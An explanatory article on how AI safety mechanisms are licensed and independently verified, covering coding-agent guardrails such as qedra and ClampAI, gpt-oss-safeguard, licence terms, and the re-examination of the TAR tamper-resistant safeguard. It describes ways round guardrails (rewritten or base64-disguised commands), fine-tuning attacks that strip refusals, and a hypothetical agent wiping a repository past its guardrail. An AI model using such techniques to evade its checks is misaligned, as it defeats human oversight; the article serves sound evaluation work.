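# Open-source licensing and independent verification of AI safety mechanisms

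## What is published and what is claimed

A safety mechanism is any code, model, training method or procedure used to prevent harmful behaviour by an AI system. Developers publish many such mechanisms, often in a form that anyone may inspect, use and change, and some claim to have proved theirs safe. Independent verification means other people investigating whether such a claim is true by reading the code, rerunning the tests, checking the proof or trying to break the mechanism. How much they can verify depends largely on which parts the developer has published and how precise the claim is.

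qedra is a convenient case because one person runs it and its documentation is unusually frank. It is a program for AI coding agents, which are language models that write software and run commands on a real computer. Before an agent runs a command, writes a file or alters the project's history in git (the standard system for recording versions of code), qedra checks the request and refuses it if it looks destructive. The developer put the code in a public repository under the MIT licence and asked for donations on the funding site Manifund. The Manifund application is titled *qedra a formally verified guardrail for ai coding agents*, and in it the developer writes that a theorem prover checks the git rules and "can prove it has no holes". A quick reader will take this to mean that qedra is provably safe.

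The developer's actual claim is narrower, since the same application limits the proof to the git rules and describes the other rules as heuristics. In *agent-guardrail*, the tool's documentation, ss1738 explains how each threat is handled. The proof covers three ways of overwriting the history of a protected branch. qedra relies on pattern matching over the command's text to guard against repository deletion, leaked secrets, stolen cloud credentials and back doors, and an attacker can evade this by writing the same command in another form. ss1738 also points out that git servers can refuse the forbidden changes themselves, so most of the tool's value lies outside the one part that is proved.

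Similar tools are easy to find. On PyPI, the public index of Python packages, a developer at the National University of Singapore offers an MIT-licensed tool that caps an agent's spending and blocks actions that break declared rules. The tool was originally listed as *ConstrAI*, on a page that advertises "provable guarantees", and is now listed as *ClampAI*. Rashie and Rashi (2026) built a guardrail for financial agents and translated American securities rules into formal logic for it. Among larger teams, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) released *LlamaFirewall*, an open-source guardrail system for agents, and Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) combined a computer-checked theorem with a long series of tests in *LEANGUARD*.

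### Kinds of safety mechanism

All of these are guardrails, which are programs or models, separate from the main AI system, that screen its inputs, outputs or actions. A built-in safeguard is safety behaviour trained into the model's own weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Large developers use both. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes training the company's models to respond safely and then running separate classifiers over their inputs and outputs. In some launches, the safety reasoning in this second layer used as much as 16% of total computing power.

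An outsider can remove a guardrail from the system and examine it alone, but cannot do this with a built-in safeguard. A test of the whole system may also fail to show which layer stopped an attack. In one of qedra's demonstrations, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude read a planted malicious instruction and declined to follow it, so the guardrail had nothing to block. That run provides no evidence for qedra, and ss1738 does not present it as evidence.

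Test suites and auditing tools measure whether other mechanisms prevent harm, but do not prevent it themselves. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities from an international conference, puts audit techniques and benchmarks under their own heading and warns that research benchmarks fail to capture the complexities of the real world. It also observes that the line between building a system and controlling it afterwards depends on what counts as the system, so a filter that blocks questions about bioweapons can fall on either side. A developer who writes "the system is safe" should therefore say whether the system is the model, the filter or both.

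### The parts a developer can publish

Few developers release everything. The usual parts are separable, and each lets an outsider check something different.

| Part | What an outsider can do with it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Read the rules, run the program, look for ways round it | Whether a given service runs this version |
| Weights | Run the model on any input, measure its errors, train it further | Which examples taught it its judgments |
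| Training data | Look for gaps, wrong labels and overlap with the test questions | Whether the released model really came from these data |
| Policies and thresholds | Compare what the mechanism should block with what a user needs it to block | Whether the mechanism applies them correctly |
| Test results | See which cases the developer tried, and recompute the totals if the raw records are there | Whether the result returns on other cases |
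| Proofs | Let a computer check every step, and read the statement at the end | Whether that statement describes the harm a user worries about |

Releases often omit a part that outsiders need for verification. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of models that classify text according to a policy the user supplies at the moment of use. OpenAI released the weights, but it obtained some of its published accuracy figures with internal policies, which an outsider would also need to reproduce those figures. LeanGuard is an example of how readable a policy can be. For one benchmark, Sankar and colleagues wrote 45 rules for 43 tools in 583 lines, which a patient reviewer could read in about a day. Even when code is published, outsiders cannot tell from the code alone whether a remote service runs it. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin (2026) proposes cryptographic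 evidence that a guardrail ran, but warns that a malicious developer could still jailbreak that guardrail.

Copyright normally reserves copying and changing code to its author, so publishing code does not by itself let others reuse it. They also need a licence, which is the author's standing permission, with conditions attached. The MIT licence on qedra and the Apache 2.0 licence on gpt-oss-safeguard are both permissive, meaning that they allow use, change and resale for any purpose on light conditions, but neither licence is evidence that the mechanism works.

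"Open weights" means that anyone can download the model's parameters. This is a weaker condition than open source, but people often confuse the two. In the gpt-oss-safeguard announcement, OpenAI calls the models "open-weight", while the chief technology officer of ROOST, a partner organisation that works on open safety tools, calls the same release "open source". An ordinary program's source code is what its programmers write and edit, and anyone who has it can see every rule and rebuild the program. Weights are closer to the finished product. Anyone who has them can run them and train them further, but cannot read rules from them, and cannot rebuild them from scratch without the training code and data. A permissive licence grants the right to modify the weights but does not provide that code or data.

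### Tested, bounded, proved

Developers use the word "safe" for claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the mechanism passed some tests. For example, qedra's main demonstration runs eight actions chosen by the developer through the program, which blocks the six destructive ones and allows the two legitimate ones. This does not show how the program handles other actions.

A statistical bound goes further because it also covers inputs nobody has tested. If a mechanism fails on a fraction *p* of all inputs and a tester draws *n* inputs at random, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper bound on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, after a test with no failures. The bound is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. For six successes out of six, it is 39%.

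qedra's larger test looks much better on this arithmetic. The developer ran it over 3,790 real commands from 49 popular software projects and reports that it wrongly blocked none, which would put the rate of false alarms below about 0.08%. But the formula assumes a random sample of the commands the tool will meet in use, and a mechanism that nobody adjusts after seeing the results. The commands came from the projects' automated build scripts, not from AI agents at work. And by ss1738's own account the sample first exposed four false alarms, which the developer then repaired, so the zero is the count after the repair. The four, or about one command in 950, are probably the better guide to how qedra would treat commands it has not met. ss1738 does not in fact claim a statistical bound, and adds that the sample contains no attacks.

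The problem is worse for attacks, because attackers do not choose their methods at random. ClampAI stopped 35 of 39 kinds of attack in its developer's tests, which the PyPI page gives as 89.7%. The same page names techniques behind the four that got through, including commands disguised in base64, a common text encoding. An attacker who reads the page will use those techniques, so the 89.7% figure is a very poor guide to how well ClampAI would stop that attacker.

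Of the three claims, only a proof covers inputs an attacker picks on purpose, because it covers every input within its scope. It gives no information about anything outside that scope. Sankar and colleagues prove that if LeanGuard allows a tool call (a request by which an agent acts on the world, such as a refund or a booking), the call satisfies the written policy. They also measured harm on a benchmark of malicious instructions, where attacks given directly to the agent succeeded 57.9% of the time without LeanGuard and 5.9% with it. The remaining successes do not contradict the theorem, because some attacks do their damage in the text of the agent's reply, without a forbidden call. In the customer-service and travel tests, these attacks still worked in 30.2% of guarded runs. LeanGuard also reduced agents' success at legitimate tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%, under a policy that gave them no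 permission to change any records.

ClampAI's developer labels every claim PROVEN, CONDITIONAL (proved under stated assumptions), EMPIRICAL (measured on tests) or HEURISTIC (best effort). This is good practice, but each label rests on the developer's word until someone checks it.

### What a formal proof about software is

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets its specification, an exact statement of a property it should have. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes it as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the specification. The procedure gives a yes or no answer on whether the system has the property in that environment. A no usually comes with a counterexample, a concrete run in which the property fails, and some tools support a yes with a proof that others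 can check.

qedra's git check is small enough to follow through. The system is the set of rules by which the guard allows or blocks a git action. The environment is the class of all git actions that the developer's model can express, each with an operation and a branch. The specification is that, for every action *a*,

allows(*a*) implies not rewrites-protected-history(*a*).

The developer hands this to z3, an automated theorem prover. It treats the operation and the branch as unknowns and searches for values that would make the guard allow an action that rewrites protected history. If no such values exist, the implication holds for every action in the class. When the developer deletes the rule about rebasing (a git operation that rewrites earlier versions), z3 immediately returns a counterexample, a rebase on the main branch. ss1738 wrote the specification separately from the guard's rules.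 This matters because a specification copied from the rules would hold whatever the rules were.

z3 examined a model of qedra's rules, and ss1738 says that the proof does not extend to the Python program that implements them or to the part that interprets shell commands. Sankar and colleagues narrowed this gap by writing LeanGuard's rules in Lean, a language in which the same code can be run and be the subject of a proof. The gap between a model of the environment and the environment itself is harder to close. ClampAI, for instance, relies on the effects that a programmer declares for each action. If the programmer declares that an action deletes one file and it actually deletes a hundred, ClampAI counts one, and every theorem about the count remains true.

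According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), provably correct software already ships in cryptography, compilers and operating-system kernels. Those are programs whose correct behaviour can be written down. Seshia and colleagues have no ready specification for a component that must tell humans from other objects in a camera image. They advise specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead, for example that a vehicle keeps a minimum distance from every object. Large neural networks are also hard to model, even when they are no longer being trained. These difficulties largely explain why proofs in this field tend to cover guardrails, which can be short and deterministic, rather than built-in safeguards.

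Song and colleagues separate verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). Even a flawless proof settles only the first question. For qedra, validation includes asking whether protecting the history of the main branch is what a user most needs, and z3 cannot help with that.

### Repeating a result and attacking it

Outsiders can test a claim in three ways. One is reproduction, which means rerunning the original code on the original data. It can show that the published material produces the reported numbers. qedra includes a script for this. A successful run would confirm the figure of zero false alarms but would retain any bias in the choice of commands.

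Replication means testing the same claim with new code, data or models, and it can show whether the result depended on the original choices. qedra's second sample partly did this. It was larger than the first, which contained 2,836 commands from 12 projects, and it exposed the four errors that the first had missed. But the same developer chose and ran both samples, so an outsider's sample would be stronger evidence. Sankar and colleagues ran all their LeanGuard experiments on a single model family, Qwen, so the obvious replication would use other models.

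In an adversarial evaluation, someone who knows the mechanism tries to make it fail. One success disproves a claim that the mechanism never fails, while a failed attempt shows only that this attacker couldn't break it in the time available. LeanGuard's benchmark, a general collection of attacks on agents, is not an adversarial evaluation in this sense, and neither are qedra's demonstrations. qedra's developer invites people to look for flaws and, in the Manifund application, sets aside 15% of a $40,000 budget for an outside review of the git policy and the cryptography. No funder had committed any money at the time of that application.

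## Choosing a licence

qedra's developer invites strangers to look for flaws in the program. They can accept only if they may lawfully copy and run it, and the licence also settles whether they may publish a corrected version, sell it, or keep the corrections to themselves. A developer should decide these points before release. It is easy to loosen the terms later, but often impossible to tighten them for copies that people already have.

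Four licences represent the main choices. The shortest is the MIT licence, which is three paragraphs long in *The MIT License*, published by the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that approves licences as open source. The Apache licence, reproduced in SPDX's public catalogue of licence texts as *Apache License 2.0*, gives much the same freedom in more detailed legal terms. The AGPL, set out in the Open Source Initiative's *GNU Affero General Public License version 3*, is a copyleft licence, which means that anyone who passes on a changed version must supply its source code and license it on the same terms. The fourth, the Llama 4 Community License, is use-restricted, meaning it allows copying but forbids listed uses. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* applies it to a guardrail model that labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe.

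| | MIT | Apache 2.0 | AGPL version 3 | Llama 4 Community License |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test it and publish the results | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone | Licensees who keep to Meta's use policy |
| Change it | Anyone | Anyone, but copies passed on must mark the changed files | Anyone, but copies passed on must state the change and its date | Licensees, who own their changes |
| Resell it | Yes | Yes | Yes, though buyers may give it away | Yes, inside a product or service, unless the seller had over 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out |
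| Close the code | Yes | Yes | Not in copies passed on, nor in a changed version that people use over a network | Yes, but Meta's terms stay attached |
| Patents | No clause | Each contributor licenses the patents its contribution needs; a user who sues over patents in the work loses that licence | Each contributor licenses its essential patents; users may not bring patent suits over the program | A general grant of Meta's rights; a user who sues claiming that Llama infringes loses the whole licence |
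| Trademarks | No clause | No rights, except to describe where the work came from | The author may add a term refusing them | Only "Llama", which must begin the name of any derived model |
| Notices | Keep the copyright notice and licence text | Keep the licence, existing notices and any NOTICE file | Keep all notices and the licence, and supply the source | Include the agreement and a notice, and display "Built with Llama" |
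| End of permission | No clause | Irrevocable, apart from the patent rule | Irrevocable for users who meet the conditions | Meta may end it for any breach, and the user must then delete the model |

None of the four texts forbids testers from publishing unflattering results, but Llama Guard is harder to test than the table suggests. Meta asks for a full legal name, date of birth and organisation before anyone can download the model. A thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, quotes a further term that withholds the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models from individuals and companies based in the European Union. Meta describes Llama Guard 4, which reads images as well as text, as "natively multimodal", so on a plain reading a researcher based in Paris has no permission to run it.

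A licence's rules on changes matter more for a safety mechanism than for most software, because a change can invalidate the evidence that it works. Someone could delete qedra's rule about rebasing, which its proof depends on, and pass on the result under the same name and description. The MIT licence would require them only to keep the copyright notice and licence text. Under Apache or the AGPL, they would also have to record that they had changed the program, so users would at least have a warning that the proof may no longer apply. The AGPL also lets an author add a term forbidding misrepresentation of the program's origin.

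Copyleft does not always require a company to publish its changes. A company may change an AGPL program and run it privately without publishing the source. Under the ordinary GPL, it may also offer a changed version to the public over a network without publishing the source. The AGPL instead requires the operator to offer the source to users who interact with the changed version remotely. But a guardrail usually sits behind another program, and the licence does not make clear whether a chatbot's users "interact" with the filter that reads their messages. It is also unclear what the AGPL would require for model weights. It defines source code as the preferred form for making changes, which for weights could mean the weights themselves or could include the training data.

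### Why an open-source licence cannot forbid misuse

If a developer who worries about misuse adds a ban on, say, surveillance to the MIT licence, the result is no longer an open-source licence. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) lists ten criteria, and the sixth bars any restriction on using a program in a particular field, such as business or genetic research. The stated aim is to stop licences from shutting companies out. But the rule has no exception for harmful fields, so an open-source licence cannot forbid use in weapons research either.

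The fifth criterion of the Open Source Definition bars discrimination against persons or groups, and the sixth bars discrimination against fields of endeavour. Meta's Llama 4 licence conflicts with both, since it incorporates a use policy and withholds its standard permission from the largest companies. ScanCode LicenseDB, a licence database, lists the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy 2025* under "Proprietary Free". The AGPL allows anyone who receives the program to remove restrictions added to the licence.

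A use restriction does little to stop someone who is willing to break it. Suppose a fraudster downloads Llama Guard to find out which messages it lets through. The licence does not technically prevent this. Meta would have to discover the misuse, identify him and end his licence, which would contractually oblige him to delete his copy. If he didn't, Meta could sue him in California. But someone committing fraud already faces more serious legal risks than a claim for breach of contract. The download form might help Meta identify him, unless he lied on it or got the weights from someone else.

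The restriction has more effect on companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect. It also lets the licensor act against a known company without proving that it committed a crime. Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) also restrict use, through standard clauses about behaviour. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found that 12.1% of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had these licences, while 61.5% had open-source licences. The paper argues that licensors need new tools to track whether users comply. Without such tools, licensors will mostly learn of breaches by accident.

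### What the licence promises about safety

All four licences provide the work "as is". The MIT text excludes any warranty of "fitness for a particular purpose", a legal promise that a product will do the job its buyer needs it for. The Apache licence makes users solely responsible for deciding whether using the work is appropriate, and the AGPL makes them bear the entire risk of its quality and performance. Meta's disclaimer also covers Llama Guard's outputs, so Meta does not guarantee that a message labelled safe is safe. Its licence adds an indemnity, which requires users to protect Meta against third-party claims arising from their use of the model.

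These terms apply regardless of what developers write in the README, a software project's introductory page. ClampAI's "provable guarantees" come with an MIT licence that disclaims every warranty. This is not dishonest, because a theorem can be true of a program whose author accepts no legal responsibility for it. But a buyer who wants someone to accept liability for a failure needs a separate contract. The Apache licence expressly allows anyone who redistributes the work to sell a warranty on it, provided that they do so on their own behalf and protect the other contributors from the resulting claims.

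A disclaimer cannot override the law, and of the four licences, only MIT's lacks wording to this effect. In the European Union, the revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, will apply to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product. Manufacturers will be liable for harm caused by defects even without proof of carelessness, and no contract term can exclude this liability.

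Article 2 of the directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to the recitals, which explain how to read the articles, contributing such software to an open repository does not count as putting it on the market. Supplying it for a price is commercial. So is supplying it in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. If a company builds a volunteer's free program into a commercial product, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for the program's defects.

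The exemption therefore probably protects someone who publishes a guardrail as a hobby, but probably would not cover a paid, hosted version of the same guardrail. Meta would find it harder to rely on the exemption, because it collects personal data before the download and its licence restricts use. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a free release by a company that sells related services. The directive also covers only death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used professionally. If a coding agent gets past its guardrail and wipes a company's repository, the directive gives the company no claim for the lost data.

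### The release of gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025 OpenAI released the weights of its guardrail model, gpt-oss-safeguard, under a permissive licence. The model comes in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. OpenAI says on the download page that the larger one fits on a single H100, a processor common in data centres. A university group could therefore test it without a large budget.

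The announcement names only the Apache 2.0 licence, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) says that the models are available under Apache 2.0 "and our gpt-oss usage policy". OpenAI's *USAGE POLICY*, the copy published with gpt-oss-20b, one of the base models, has only two sentences, although it sounds like a use restriction of Meta's kind. The first sentence says the aim is for people to use the tools "safely, responsibly, and democratically". The second says that anyone who uses the model agrees to comply with all applicable law.

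OpenAI's policy has users agree to obey the law, which they must do anyway, so it adds little in practice. It still raises a legal question, because the Open Source Definition lets a licence remind users of export laws but not incorporate those restrictions, and an agreement to obey all law comes close to incorporating them. OpenAI's help page also describes commercial use of the base models as "subject to" the policy. But Apache's copyright grant is irrevocable and the policy specifies no penalty, so it is hard to see how OpenAI could use the policy to revoke anyone's licence.

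OpenAI seems to have relied more on testing than on legal terms to deal with unintended use. It recommends the models for classifying content and advises against using them as chatbots. The Apache licence permits both uses, so OpenAI tested how the models behave in conversation and published the results. OpenAI overstates the patent protection on its download page, where it says that Apache lets people build without "patent risk". The licence covers only patents that contributors can license, so a third party who holds a patent could still sue, and the licence disclaims any warranty against infringement.

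OpenAI describes gpt-oss-safeguard as an open-weight implementation of an approach it uses in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. It did not release that tool, the policies the tool applies in OpenAI's products, or the small classifiers that select content for the tool to examine. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* explains how to write policies for the models and points to ready-made ones on risks to teenagers, which OpenAI published separately.

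OpenAI's announcement treats the released model, gpt-oss-safeguard, as separate from its internal Safety Reasoner and reports separate scores for them. Safety Reasoner did marginally better on ToxicChat, a public set of questions that people put to a chatbot. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* makes the release sound more complete, saying that everyone can now study a moderation model "currently used in some of the most consequential products for safety". An outsider who finds a weakness in gpt-oss-safeguard has good reason to suspect the same weakness in ChatGPT's filters, but has not demonstrated it.

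ROOST also calls the release a permanent resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". This is a fair description of the rights, because Apache's copyright licence is perpetual and irrevocable, and anyone with a copy may pass it on. OpenAI could take down its download page, stop maintaining the models or put the next version under stricter terms, but the permission for the released version would remain. Permanence is a drawback if someone finds a serious flaw, because OpenAI can publish a corrected model but cannot recall the faulty one. This is one reason to decide before release what to withhold.

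### Whether the terms survive reuse

Developers often build on each other's models, and the original licence terms can be lost at each step. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face into 140,000 software projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. In 35.5% of cases where developers built a model into an application, they dropped restrictive clauses by releasing the application under a permissive licence.

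*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found the same tendency among models alone. The study covers about two million models on Hugging Face and compares each model's licence with those of the models derived from it. The researchers arranged the licences in an order that 84% of the changes follow. Seven of the first eight are commercial licences from Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma families, or other restrictive licences. Derived models tend to move away from these towards permissive and copyleft licences. The researchers infer that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement.

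Figures like these don't show whether the changes were careless or deliberate, and some of the changes may have been lawful. The figures still weaken the case for relying on a use restriction. Suppose one developer adapts Llama Guard, and another builds the adapted model into a tool and labels the whole tool MIT. A company that installs the tool will see permission for any use and won't read Meta's use policy. The second developer had no right to waive Meta's terms, so the label does not free the company from that policy, and the company has taken on a legal risk without knowing it.

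*Delete USAGE_POLICY*, by the Hugging Face user Kenan023214, removed OpenAI's two-sentence usage policy from a repository. This is only one case, and the deletion may not breach the Apache licence, which protects the licence text, existing notices and files named NOTICE. Developers who care about their terms should put them where they are likely to be copied along with the work. The AGPL's instructions recommend a notice at the start of every source file. Software can catch some of the remaining problems. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that encodes almost 200 licence clauses, and they report that it can resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications. Someone adopting a guardrail can also trace it back to its first publisher and read the licence there.

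### Matching the licence to the aim

A permissive licence is the obvious choice for wide adoption, and Apache is usually better than MIT for a safety mechanism. Its patent clause removes one worry for companies, and its requirement to mark changed files helps users tell the tested version from later ones. MIT is reasonable for a small tool whose author holds no patents and wants terms that anyone can read in a minute.

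Any of the three open-source licences gives outside testers the rights they need. Missing parts, identity checks and regional exclusions hinder testers more than the choice between MIT and the AGPL. A developer who must use a restrictive licence can at least add written permission to run adversarial evaluations and publish the results. Permission does not guarantee that outsiders will examine a published mechanism.

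The AGPL suits a developer who wants improvements to stay public, particularly when the mechanism is ordinary code and competitors might offer it as an online service. The developer will probably lose some users, because a company that merges the guardrail into its own program and distributes the result must license the whole program under the AGPL. Running the guardrail as a separate program can avoid this. A sole author can also sell a commercial licence to companies that dislike the AGPL, since the copyright owner may offer the same code under several licences. Once other people have contributed code, the author needs their agreement too.

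Licences are least effective at limiting use. A use-restricted licence is worth considering if the likely violators are established companies and the developer has the money and will to enforce it. To guard against anonymous attackers, developers should withhold any part of a mechanism they believe would be dangerous if misused, or offer it only through a service that can deny access.

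## What outsiders have found by examining published safety mechanisms

A permissive licence lets outsiders examine a safety mechanism but gives them no reason to do so. People who argue for publishing these mechanisms often assume that outsiders will examine them and find faults. The history of open-source software gives mixed support to the assumption that outsiders will examine what is published. There is better support for the assumption that they will find faults when they do, at least in built-in safeguards meant to resist removal by attackers.

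### Two arguments for openness

The older argument comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist teaching in Paris, wrote that a military cipher must not depend on the secrecy of its design, since the enemy may well get hold of it. Only the key, a short secret that the users can change, should need protection. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs's principle. Its supporters argue that a design which fails once the enemy has read it was never secure, so its owner loses little by publishing it and may hear about the failure sooner. They don't claim that publishing a design makes it stronger.

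Kerckhoffs's principle is an awkward fit for safety mechanisms because many of them have no key. qedra's protection against repository deletion relies on patterns that anyone can read in its public code, so an attacker who has read them has no secret left to discover. Open weights are a harder case because the attacker has the whole mechanism and can alter it. By Kerckhoffs's standard, a safeguard built into an open-weight model is secure only if it holds against someone who can retrain the model.

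The other argument is that if enough people read the code, each fault will be obvious to one of them. In the 1990s the programmer Eric Raymond summarized this as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The argument relies on a prediction that many people will read the code, and it fails if nobody does.

Heartbleed is the usual counterexample to the claim that faults in public code are found quickly. OpenSSL is an open-source library that a large share of websites use to encrypt their traffic. In March 2012 its developers released a version that lacked a check on the length of a message. This let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory, which might contain passwords or the server's private key. The faulty code was short and public, yet nobody disclosed the fault until April 2014, after an engineer at Google and the Finnish security company Codenomicon independently found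 it. At the time OpenSSL had about one full-time developer and received roughly $2,000 a year in donations. Large companies that depended on the library started funding it only after the disclosure.

Heartbleed is evidence against Raymond's prediction but not against Kerckhoffs's principle. The people who found the fault worked for companies that paid for security research. The library had far more users than that, but most had no reason to read its code. Finding faults probably depends more on how many people have a reason to look than on how many are allowed to.

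### What the developers of TAR claimed

Developers commonly train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of their own choosing. Earlier work had shown that a few steps of fine-tuning could remove the refusals. In August 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues published *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which presented TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), a method meant to make safeguards withstand fine-tuning by an attacker. They described the results as the first safeguards for language models with strong robustness to a wide variety of fine-tuning attacks.

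TAR has two stages. The developers first apply an ordinary safeguard that scrambles the model's internal representation of text on a hazardous subject. They then train the model against simulated attackers. In each round, the training program takes the current weights θ, lets a simulated attacker fine-tune them for up to 64 steps, measures how much of the safeguard is left, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack will do less damage. The training minimises

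λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ).

L_TR is low when the safeguard survives an attack, and E is the average over the simulated attackers. L_retain is low when the model keeps its harmless abilities, and the two λ values set the balance between these aims. When Tamirisa and colleagues raised λ_TR from 1 to 4, the model's average score on hazardous biology after attack fell from 39.9% to 35.2%, but its general knowledge score also fell, from 62.5% to 54.7%.

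The developers measured hazardous knowledge with a public benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%. The questions test expert knowledge close to weapons work, not weapons instructions, so the scores measure danger only indirectly. They then attacked their own safeguarded version of Llama 3, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, using 26 simulated adversaries in biosecurity and 24 each in chemical security and cybersecurity. Most of the attacks ran for 500 fine-tuning steps. The table gives the percentage of hazardous questions answered correctly and includes LLMU, the rival method that performed best after attack, for comparison.

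| Subject | No safeguard | TAR before attack | TAR after attack, average | LLMU after attack, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 |

On these figures, TAR performed far better than its rivals, although it lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 percentage points. The developers claimed less for a second version, which was designed to keep refusing harmful requests. After fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 63.9% of the time on this version, compared with 72.5% on the ordinary model.

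An average over many attackers makes any safeguard look better than it is, because a real attacker can try several methods and keep the best result. Tamirisa and colleagues tested their own safeguard, TAR, more than most developers do. They reported that its robustness varied with the type of attack, and they added some of their adversaries after those attacks broke earlier versions.

### The re-examination of TAR

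Researchers from Princeton and Google tested TAR and another published safeguard, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025). They started with the original developers' code and released weights. For TAR, they repeated three of the original attacks on biosecurity knowledge five times each, with different random choices each time.

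The reruns reproduced TAR's published results, with all the reported numbers falling within their range, but they also showed that repeated attacks could defeat the safeguard. In all three cases, the best of the five runs brought the model's score above 60%, close to that of the original model with no safeguard. These findings are compatible because the outcome of an attack varies between runs. If a single attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, a developer who tries once will probably see the safeguard hold, but an attacker who tries five times has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once. Qi and colleagues found much the same with RepNoise. They reproduced its published results exactly, but in some settings their most successful reruns left the protected model about as harmful as the unprotected one.

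Some of the faults had nothing to do with tampering. The first released version of TAR scored near 25% on the hazardous biology questions under the standard procedure, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues changed how they asked the questions and read the answers. A second version fixed this but reacted too strongly to harmless biology questions. The researchers concluded from further tests that neither safeguard had really removed the information it was supposed to.

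They also objected to how the original paper presented its evidence. The paper advertised tests against 28 adversaries and resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In biosecurity, 20 of the 28 adversaries used the same kind of attack on the same data with different settings, and the main table gave only the mean. The paper's results included an attack that largely broke the safeguard, but its security claims did not emphasise this.

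TAR's developers investigated and describe two causes in the revised paper. The data meant to preserve the model's harmless abilities had contained a significant amount of the hazardous material, which explained the odd behaviour of the first version. A software library had also overridden their random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, so their test attacks had presented data only in orders already used to train the safeguard. After correcting both faults, Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that robustness at 1,000 steps varied from run to run. They now claim resistance to "hundreds of steps" and report results averaged over three runs.

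Qi and colleagues' re-examination does not refute this narrower claim, since their attacks lasted 1,000 steps and the revised paper mostly uses 500. But the evidence for resistance at 500 steps comes largely from the developers' own tests, and such resistance may offer little protection in practice. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They leave open whether attackers would be held back by how hard it is to obtain suitable training data.

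### How the release made this possible

The re-examination of TAR took a little over four months, whereas Heartbleed went undiscovered for about two years. The open-source software index Ecosyste.ms dates TAR's code repository to 1 August 2024 in its entry *Official Repository for "Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs"* (2024). The first version of *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* appeared on 10 December.

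TAR's code is under the MIT licence, and at least one outsider has copied it under those terms. The same index lists a copy of the *Official Repository for "Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs"* under the username boyiwei, presumably Boyi Wei, one of the two lead researchers on the re-examination. The code would have been much less useful without the weights. Training a TAR model took eight high-end processors, and the developers could have objected that outsiders had trained their own model incorrectly. Testing the developers' own weights ruled out that objection. The developers could still ask for a test of their newer version, and Qi and colleagues agreed to one.

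The MIT licence on the code did not settle the terms for the weights, which derive from Meta's Llama 3 and so carry Meta's conditions on derived models. Qi and colleagues state, without giving a reason, that the Princeton researchers ran all the evaluations on Llama models, although several co-authors worked at Google. One plausible reason is that Meta's licences withhold their standard permission from the largest technology companies. If so, a licence condition kept some experienced testers out of the experiments, which went ahead only because those testers had university colleagues.

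### Wider tests of built-in safeguards

Later studies have tested many models under the same conditions. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had published safeguards, including TAR. They scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where a high score means a compliant, specific and convincing answer. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. The limit matters because tampering can remove a model's competence along with its refusals, leaving it of little use to an attacker.

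All 21 models failed, each with a worst-case score above 0.74, whatever its maker, size or safeguard. TAR reduced the worst-case score from 0.88 for the unprotected Llama model to about 0.76. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on general knowledge, against about 0.45 for the unprotected model. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 8 percentage points of this loss, and wrong answers for the rest. The loss was much larger than the developers had reported, though they used a different test.

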